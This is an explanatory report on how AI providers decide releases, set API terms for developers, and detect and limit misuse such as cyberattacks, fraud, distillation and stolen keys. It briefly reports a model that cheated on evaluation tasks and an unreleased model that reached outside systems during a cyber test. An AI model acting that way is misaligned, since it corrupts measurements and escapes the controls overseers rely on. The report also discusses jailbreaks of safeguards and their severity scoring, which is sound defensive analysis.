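The main evidence came from a test called VulnLMP. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol searched for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time, with a large computing budget and many lines of investigation in parallel. A crash counted only as a lead, and to show a real security problem, the model had to produce evidence that a separate system could confirm.

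OpenAI named Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, as Sol's targets. Sol found credible flaws and, in some cases, gained limited control over the target program, but it did not combine these steps into a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

Outside testers found a model that was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but still limited:

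- The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges involving current, commonly used software and hardware. It solved 19, including none of the nine hardest.
- The UK's AI Security Institute ran Sol ten times on a simulated corporate network. It completed the 32-step attack seven times, against two for GPT-5.5. The network was simpler than a real company's.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Sol cheated so often on its software tasks that the resulting score was not a robust measure of ability. This test concerned AI research, but it shows how a model's behaviour can spoil a measurement.

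These results support OpenAI's finding, but the finding depends on how the threshold is worded. Some of the flaws that Sol found for Irregular were serious and previously unknown, including one that let read-only users of a widely used database change or delete its data. A model counts as Critical only if it can do this at every level of severity and across many hardened systems. A failed test also shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools and time it had. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the release began with about 20 companies, which the US government had approved. The government had also asked for the limited preview, so it is hard to tell how cautious OpenAI would have been on its own.

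On 1 September, less than eight weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model, Astra, was the first to meet the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for releasing Astra but did not rule out a release.

By then OpenAI had already slowed some of its development. In August, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test and OpenAI had received early evidence about Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use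 and external release. OpenAI now decides on access for outside developers after a longer series of decisions about whether to train a model and let staff use it.

### Revenue, computing power and competition

Revenue gives providers a reason to release their models. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not published a calculation of the revenue it would lose by waiting, so any claim that revenue affected a particular decision is an inference. There is some evidence that speed mattered to Anthropic, which said that it prioritized classifiers that caught as much as possible "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise later. In the meantime, the classifiers caught more harmless requests from customers.

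Computing capacity affected how much people could use Claude Fable 5 and how they paid for it. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic would include the model in its subscription plans only until 22 June, then charge subscribers separately until it had enough capacity. When the model returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week before they had to pay extra. Limited capacity may also have made it convenient to release Mythos Preview to only a few partners, but this is speculation, and Anthropic attributes that decision to cyber risk.

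Providers also worry about being copied. Fable 5 has classifiers that look for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. They also look for work on building leading language models, such as designing AI chips or systems for training models across many machines. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other companies that may build dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the cyber and biology filters as consistent with Anthropic's views but called the limits on model development the damaging part of the company's safety story.

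Safety and self-interest both give Anthropic a reason for this restriction, so it is hard to tell from the restriction alone which mattered more. If safety were the only reason, one might expect Anthropic to exempt rivals with strong safeguards. Anthropic describes the limit by type of work and mentions no such exemption, which suggests that competition played some part, although the difficulty of checking a rival's safeguards could also explain the omission.

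A provider could also hold back a strong model to give its own products an advantage. Companies can benefit from a model before outsiders do, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release and Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. This does not show that they delay release to gain an advantage. With Fable 5, outside developers could use the API from the first day, while flat-rate subscribers to Anthropic's own apps faced tighter limits. The stronger evidence of an in-house advantage is that Anthropic can use the model to build its next one, while Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop outsiders from using it to build a rival.

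### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Providers often decide whether a risk is acceptable by considering the marginal risk, which is the harm the release would add beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a free model already helps criminals write convincing scam emails, withholding another model that is equally good at it prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits.

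Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow release decisions to consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from models already available. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models, and notes that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few protections. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

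The comparison is most convincing when someone gives the same task to several models. The government order against Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. This is good evidence that this jailbreak added little, but Anthropic wanted to put the model back on sale, and its tests don't show what a more serious jailbreak might make possible.

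A comparison with an earlier model can also miss improvements in reliability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that the most severe flaws Sol found did not show a new level of ability, because GPT-5.5 had found them too. Each success also cost about as much as before, or slightly more. But Sol completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two, so Sol would be much more useful to an attacker even though both models can complete the attack.

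The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose attackers succeed against a certain kind of target 10% of the time, and each new model raises this by two percentage points. A provider that accepts any increase below three points would approve ten such models, by which time attackers would succeed 30% of the time. Limiting each increase therefore does not limit the total. Several companies can produce the same result together if each justifies its release by comparing its model with the others' latest ones.

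The objection is sound when a provider looks only at the latest increase, but the baseline does not have to rise with every release. A model that attackers can't get, such as Mythos Preview, should not count towards the baseline. A provider can also withdraw a model from its API, though not weights that people have already downloaded. New models can also help defenders. OpenAI argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders a chance to repair their software first, but expected that this advantage might shrink.

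A provider can measure a model's risk against a fixed baseline that later releases cannot move. Anthropic partly does this in its threshold for new biological weapons, which depends on whether a team using the model could do without a leading specialist it would need if, for example, the best AI models available were those of 2023. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. But its policy sets no maximum for total risk, and the board and trust can approve a release when that risk is high.

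Anthropic's assessments suggest that the total risk is rising. The company judged the risk of catastrophe from new biological and chemical weapons to be low for Mythos 5, but higher than for any of its previous models. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release.

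## What must an outside developer agree to, and who checks?

Outside developers accept many duties at sign-up, but providers rarely check in advance whether developers can meet them. Since November 2026, however, OpenAI has required prior approval for routers, gateways and other services that pass on direct access to its models.

### Signing up

Suppose the company making the Spanish app is small and chooses an OpenAI model. It enters a contract by clicking "I agree". Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the company must give accurate account details. It may build the model into its own product and offer that product to end users, but it may not lease out its account, buy or sell API keys, or configure the service to avoid usage limits.

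In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisation verification for access to some models, because an email address and a payment card reveal little about a customer. Someone at the organisation submits a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This slows down banned customers who try to return under new names. It also shuts out people who have no suitable document, and OpenAI does not learn from it what the customer will build.

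OpenAI also limits how much a new customer can use. In 2025, a customer who had paid $5 could spend up to $100 a month, while one who had paid $1,000 and waited 30 days could spend up to $200,000. These limits protect OpenAI from unpaid bills. They also restrict what a fraudster can do with a new account, but only slightly, since at $10 per million output tokens, $100 pays for 10 million tokens, or about 50,000 scam emails of 200 tokens each.

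### Banned uses and sensitive fields

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban fraud, harassment, weapons development, political campaigning, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty, among other things. They also ban training substitute models on OpenAI's outputs and testing OpenAI's safety without an invitation. A language app is unlikely to break most of these rules on purpose, but a pupil might ask it to write a homework essay.

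Stricter duties apply in sensitive fields such as education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine, law and migration, where a customer may not automate high-stakes actions without human review. The Spanish app can correct verb endings by itself, but if a college used its scores to decide whom to admit, a person would have to review those decisions.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson. The November 2026 version instead bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. This wording places the duty more clearly on the outside developer than on an end user who, for example, asks about a visa. The new version also forbids any suggestion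 that the AI holds a professional qualification.

Baker Donelson noted that Anthropic had made a similar change in August 2025. The main providers ban much the same things, but they differ on some points that matter to outside developers. The table compares OpenAI's current policy and its 2025 contract with the standard terms that Anthropic and Google offered API customers in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
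|---|---|---|---|
| Apps for under-18s | Allowed with a parent's or guardian's consent and limits on content | Allowed with extra safeguards, such as age checks | Not allowed |
| Medical advice | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved | A qualified professional must review it, and the app must disclose the use of AI | Not allowed |
| Storage for abuse checks | Up to 30 days by default | Up to two years for flagged content | 55 days |
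| Passing on direct access | Needs prior approval | Needs approval to resell | Not allowed |

A Spanish app for 14-year-olds would therefore have broken Google's terms no matter how carefully the company designed it, while the other two providers would not have ruled it out. Google's rule is easier to follow and enforce. The other providers' approach gives teenagers access to more products, but their safety depends on safeguards that the provider may never inspect.

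### Who answers for the end user?

OpenAI's contract makes the developer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its app. If someone sues OpenAI over the app, the developer must cover the damages and legal costs. In return, OpenAI covers the developer only against claims that OpenAI's services infringe intellectual property, and not when the developer's app or content gave rise to the claim.

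The contract limits most other liability, on both sides, to what the company paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. If the company spent $6,000 in that time and a fault at OpenAI ruined its app's launch, it could normally recover no more than $6,000, and nothing for lost profits. The limit would not apply to the company's duty to pay if a user sued OpenAI over the app's output. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one usually accepts the standard contract.

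The developer bears much of the risk without knowing precisely what precautions OpenAI expects. OpenAI's policy requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional but does not define it. It could mean that a lawyer reads every answer before it goes out, checks one in a hundred, or only writes the initial instructions. OpenAI calls its policies a reasonable bar for acceptable use and adds that they do not replace legal or professional duties, so a developer who follows them may still break the law.

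Vague wording can be justified because the same rules have to cover a hospital and a homework app, and a detailed list soon goes out of date. OpenAI tried a detailed list in March 2021, when it added case-by-case requirements for different kinds of product, and replaced it in October 2022 with an approach based on outcomes. But until then, a reviewer also told developers before launch whether their product was acceptable. Developers now have to interpret the broad standard themselves, and may not learn that OpenAI disagrees until it enforces the rule.

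Monitoring can't fully verify a developer's promise of human review. OpenAI's classifiers can examine a prompt and a reply, but the developer's reviewer works after the reply has left OpenAI's computers. A developer who has a doctor check every answer may send the same traffic as one who has no doctor.

### Logs, suspension and appeal

OpenAI's trusted access programme gives vetted users extra capabilities but doesn't automatically exempt them from logging. They need OpenAI's separate approval for that exemption, called zero data retention. When a customer leaves, OpenAI normally deletes the customer's content within 30 days, but it can keep abusive material. If OpenAI cut the customer off, it can also share information about that material to protect others.

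If one learner uses the Spanish app to write threats, OpenAI can ask the company to close that person's account, and can close it itself if the company is slow. OpenAI can also suspend the whole company's access if the company breaks the rules, if there is a security emergency, or if the law requires it. Under the 2025 contract, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but can act without warning where necessary. Once the company has fixed the problem, OpenAI must try to restore access promptly.

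OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated and apparently older contract, treated customers slightly better because OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to let them resolve the issue before suspending them. Suspending first stops harm sooner, but it does more damage when the developer is innocent, because every end user loses the product while OpenAI investigates.

A suspended developer can appeal, and OpenAI itself first decides whether it enforced its rules correctly. It says it will correct mistakes, but its usage policies set no deadline for a decision. If the appeal fails, the contract provides for up to 60 days of informal talks, followed by private arbitration instead of a court case. A small company with one product could run out of money before arbitration begins.

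### Approval for routers and gateways

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to its models, must obtain "prior review and approval". The rule, which took effect on 20 November, brings back approval before launch for one type of business, four years after OpenAI dropped it for ordinary apps.

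A model router gives outside developers one account and one API key for models from many providers. OpenRouter, one of the largest, offers more than 300 models. It charges the providers' prices plus a 5.5% fee when customers add money to their accounts. A developer can switch from GPT to Claude by changing a line of code. But OpenAI may be unable to tell a router's customers apart unless the router passes on safety identifiers.

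An app does not need approval under this rule just because it uses an OpenAI model to power its own features. The Spanish app and a shop's customer-service chatbot need no approval, though both must still follow the other usage policies. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general-purpose chat app that lets users pick a model and ask for anything, because the model powers the app's main feature but users get something close to direct access.

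EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, act on what they find and align their enforcement. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, takes the last duty to mean that a user banned from one service should not be able to carry on at another. This would be hard to enforce with safety identifiers alone, because a banned user can often get a new one by signing up with a different email address. Intermediaries would need to know more about their customers or share more information about them.

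OpenAI's usage policies do not specify how it will judge applications or how long that will take. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply, so an intermediary with a negotiated contract may be in a different position from a newcomer. Anthropic's update that autumn instead clarified which people and businesses fall under its regional restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

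### Closing a gap or protecting revenue?

OpenAI says the rule is meant to keep safeguards consistent wherever people use its models. Without it, a fraudster whom OpenAI bans could return through a router that doesn't vet its customers, and OpenAI could stop them only by cutting off the router's other customers too. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a service that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. By early July it had more than 2 million users and had handled up to 18.69 billion tokens in a day. Its customers are hard to hold accountable because they can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu therefore expects b.ai to change substantially or stop offering GPT.

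Huxiu also argues that OpenAI is protecting its revenue. Some resellers use "account pools", which combine stolen or leaked accounts with discounted subscriptions, to sell access for 5% to 30% of the official price. OpenAI may receive none of that money. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI doesn't ban intermediaries entirely because they reach customers it can't easily serve and can do some of its policing. Huxiu offers no evidence from inside OpenAI for these motives.

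The revenue argument explains action against account pools better than it explains the approval rule. OpenAI's contract already banned leasing accounts and selling keys, and someone selling stolen access is unlikely to apply for approval. The most likely applicants are services like OpenRouter, which charge full price and so bring OpenAI business. The duties that come with approval also concern misuse, not prices. Still, the rule could protect revenue indirectly. OpenAI can now act against an unapproved reseller without proving where its accounts came from, and it gains influence over companies that make it easy for customers to switch to a rival. OpenAI could want both to prevent misuse and to protect revenue. A clearer test will be whether it refuses intermediaries that have good safeguards but compete with it for customers.

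### What buyers get from unofficial resellers

Outside developers have their own reasons to want intermediaries checked. *Real Money, Fake Models*, an academic audit described by Huxiu, compared official APIs with unofficial resellers claiming to offer the same models. It tested each service's performance, its handling of unsafe requests, and whether it was running the model it advertised. To identify the models, the audit used fingerprint tests, which look for patterns in the replies that distinguish one model from another.

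The resellers' performance differed from that of the official APIs by up to 47.21%, and their safety behaviour was unpredictable. The model failed to match its advertised identity in 45.83% of the fingerprint tests, though this is not the share of resellers that were cheating. Huxiu blames the weaker answers on resellers that ration computing time and filter or rewrite replies. Rewriting might also cause a model to fail a fingerprint test, but a simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the reseller had substituted a cheaper model.

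Either way, if the Spanish company tests its app on the official model and then moves to a cheap reseller, its tests no longer apply to the product learners use. The company is still answerable to those learners for the app's output.

Some resellers also attack their customers. In a second study that Huxiu cites, *Your Agent Is Mine*, researchers bought access to 28 paid services through the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Of the 428 services, nine (about 2%) inserted malicious code into replies, 17 (about 4%) tried to use Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. These proportions are small, but a single bad reply could compromise a company's systems if its AI agent runs code without asking. OpenAI's rule helps developers avoid such services only if they can find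 out which services OpenAI has approved.

### What the provider owes in return

Providers promise outside developers much less than they ask of them. OpenAI gives months of notice before it retires most models, but its 2025 contract lets it raise prices 14 days after posting the change. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. This helps little if the customer has built its app around the missing feature. OpenAI doesn't promise any notice of changes to test versions.

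In the European Union, the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build it into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations. Providers cannot remove this duty by contract. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the inputs it accepts and their maximum size, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers can still protect trade secrets and do not have to publish the documentation.

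The duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary EU code of practice, under which they should normally answer an outside developer's request for further information within 14 days. The Spanish company could use the code to ask how reliably a model handles regional dialects, but the provider would not have to tell it how much human review is enough.

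## How is access misused, and how well do the limits hold?

A provider's terms do little to stop people who never intended to follow them. They can lie at sign-up, use a stolen API key or buy access from a reseller. Some want help with a harmful act, such as a cyberattack or fraud. Others want to copy the model's abilities into their own models or make money by selling access. Most of the public evidence comes from providers' reports on accounts they have caught, so it is a better guide to how people misuse access than to how often they do.

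### Help with a harmful act

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. About 69% of these users had Claude help them build tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more ambitious, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting the ambitious ones. The sample excludes banned accounts that Anthropic knew too little about to classify.

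Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes some of the more serious cases. A French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and got into at least 14. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20, partly through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft's threat researchers had described in July. Anthropic says it disrupted each operation and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

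Google's assessment grew more serious over the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. Google disabled their accounts and had seen no "breakthrough capabilities". By November, Google described a move from simple prompting to teams of autonomous AI agents.

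Fraud can be harder to recognise because a scammer's request often looks like a legitimate one. Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The apps charged users to keep chatting, and paid workers handled the video calls. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also covers romance scams and several covert influence campaigns.

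Influence campaigns have often produced a lot of text that few people read. Anthropic removed an account that it traced to a French advertising agency. The agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and had set up more than 250 fake accounts on X to comment on them. Hardly anyone outside the network responded. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic reached a larger audience with one Claude account, because a local FM station broadcast the material every day. Anthropic found that account through a tip from an outside research group.

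The biological cases are the hardest to classify. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts but does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In two other cases involving toxins, the classifiers let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons and the same research might lead to a painkiller.

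### Copying the model's abilities

Distillation is a normal way to make a small, cheap model from a large one, and providers do it with their own models. They object when another company secretly distills their models at scale. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and then in its September report. An exchange is one request and its reply.

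| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reported in February 2026* | | | |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| *Reported in September 2026* | | | |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
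| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. They cover periods of different lengths, so comparing totals can mislead. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day against Moonshot's 250,000. Anthropic's estimates have also grown as it has investigated. In June, Anthropic put the number for Alibaba-linked operators at 28 million, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

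The September report names two more Chinese companies without giving totals. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. A company that buys transcripts does not need an account, so the provider has none to ban.

Prompts used to distil a model can look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Investigators also looked for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and account details that matched the public profiles of a company's staff. They caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly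 half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check these attributions, because the traffic data is private. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites distillation as a reason for the export controls it supports. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has confirmed that the practice exists. It reported extraction attempts by companies and researchers around the world, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google's systems recognised in real time. But Anthropic is the only source for the scale of each Chinese company's campaign, and exchange counts don't measure how much of a rival model's ability came from copying.

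Distillation raises a safety concern as well as a commercial one. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Distillation can also expose the data of the copying company's customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer who thought they were using DeepSeek sent working passwords for a Russian government database, and those passwords ended up on an American company's computers.

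Anthropic has since made Claude's replies less useful for training, for example by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates from early evidence that this has cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller facing a 90% reduction could still match the February total of 16 million in under two months, while a 99% reduction would extend that to almost a year and a half.

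### Selling stolen and pooled access

A thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. Anthropic describes criminals who took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Many stolen keys come from outside developers who accidentally leave them in public code or inside an app that anyone can download. When the provider blocks such a key, the developer's product stops working too.

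Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It did not reach the model, but it stole keys for several providers from one company. In all these cases, the thieves took keys from customers, not from Anthropic's own systems.

Other sellers pool large numbers of accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers linked to China try to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts, and found another group using tools that combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Because bans alone have little effect on sellers who expect to lose accounts, Anthropic tries to trace a whole network to the organisation behind it, and can require suspicious users to prove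 their identity. OpenAI addresses the same problem through legitimate resellers, with its approval rule for intermediaries.

### Layers of defence

No single safeguard would catch all these people, so providers combine several. Security specialists call this defence in depth.

| Layer | What it does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Test a customer's payment details, location and sometimes identity | Stolen keys and convincing false identities |
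| Trained refusals | Make the model decline dangerous requests | Harmful requests that look legitimate |
| Classifiers | Check requests and replies as they happen | Harm that no single exchange reveals |
| Pattern analysis | Looks for coordinated activity across accounts and days | The start of a campaign, and content the provider doesn't keep |
| Bans and warnings | Remove accounts and alert other companies | People who return under new names |

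In practice, different layers' misses are related, so four layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss more than the 1 in 10,000 expected if their misses were unrelated. The dating studio's instructions looked ordinary to the model, and would probably have looked ordinary to a classifier or a human reviewer for the same reason. A new layer therefore adds most when it uses different information from the existing layers, such as payment records instead of the text of the conversation.

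Some layers also conflict with customers' privacy. The covert biology platform used services that kept no record of content, so investigators had less to examine. A hospital may need the same arrangement to protect its patients' privacy.

### The safety margin and its cost

A provider has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra band a "safety margin". The classifier blocks requests to find flaws in a program because the person asking may be an attacker rather than the program's owner. The margin goes further and covers some tasks that are very unlikely to hurt anyone, so a person who finds a small gap in the classifier will usually reach only these low-risk tasks. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted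 that this would frustrate users.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will catch 990 harmful requests and flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
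| All | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier misses only ten harmful requests, but about 99% of the requests it flags are harmless, because harmless requests are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber all the harmful ones. A provider can reasonably block a single request because it was flagged, but if it closed accounts after one flag, nearly all the people it cut off would be innocent.

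A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests may be tolerable for a developer whose users ask one question at a time, but it is much worse for a developer whose AI agent sends 50 requests to finish a job. If errors were random, about 39% of harmless jobs would be blocked at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). Real errors cluster in particular kinds of work. Suppose security companies send 100,000 of 10 million requests, nearly all harmless, and receive half of the false alarms. The classifier would then block about half of their requests and only 0.5% of everyone else's.

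The provider could narrow the margin. Suppose a less sensitive setting catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000, but would miss 100 harmful ones instead of ten. The wider margin blocks about 1,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. That is too many if the harmful request is for a scam email, but may be acceptable if it would help someone attack a power grid. It also depends on whether a blocked developer can do the work another way, such as with an older model or through a programme for vetted users.

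After the report that led to the June 2026 government order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed, so it wants providers and governments to agree on which ones matter. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026.

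With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common way to score severity. The June draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
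- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The draft scores jailbreaks on four measures but does not explain how to combine the scores. A simple average could rank two very different jailbreaks as equals. One might be easy to copy from a web page and work first time, but only get the model to explain one old software flaw. It would score high on ease and discoverability and low on the other two measures. Another might let a few experts, after days of effort, get help with attacks on many kinds of system, and its scores would be the reverse. The second could do far more damage, especially once somebody publishes it and makes it easier to use.

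Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, so the same jailbreak scores lower as weaker models improve. The criteria are still useful because they separate questions that people can test. Anyone with access to several models can check whether a weaker one can do the same task, as Anthropic did with the flaws in the June report.

### Is an API safer because the provider can watch and cut off users?

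Since GPT-3, providers have argued that an API is safer than a download because they can see misuse and stop it. The record shows more clearly that they can see misuse than that they can stop it. Providers discovered nearly everything in the threat reports because they could examine their own traffic.

Providers sometimes detect misuse early. Google recognised a distillation campaign against its models as it happened, and Anthropic removed the fake news network before it had built an audience. But the activist had access through stolen keys for a month, and Alibaba's campaign reached millions of exchanges a day. Cutting off access prevents future use, but an attacker keeps the malware that Claude helped to write and a distiller keeps the transcripts.

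Banned users often come back. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of the May bans, and when Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from barred countries kept gaining access through foreign subsidiaries. Operators spend time and money on each return, and investigators get another chance to recognise a familiar pattern. These burdens probably deter a casual scammer more than a large company that wants training data.

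Abusers can also switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may already use different models for different parts of an operation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff judged weaker. Anthropic can strengthen the safeguards on its own older models but not those on another company's models.

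How much it matters that blocked users can switch models depends on how good the next-best model is. One researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. The safeguards did not stop the researcher, but they limited the researcher to much less useful help. The safeguards would have achieved little if a model as capable as the stronger ones had been available with weaker safeguards.

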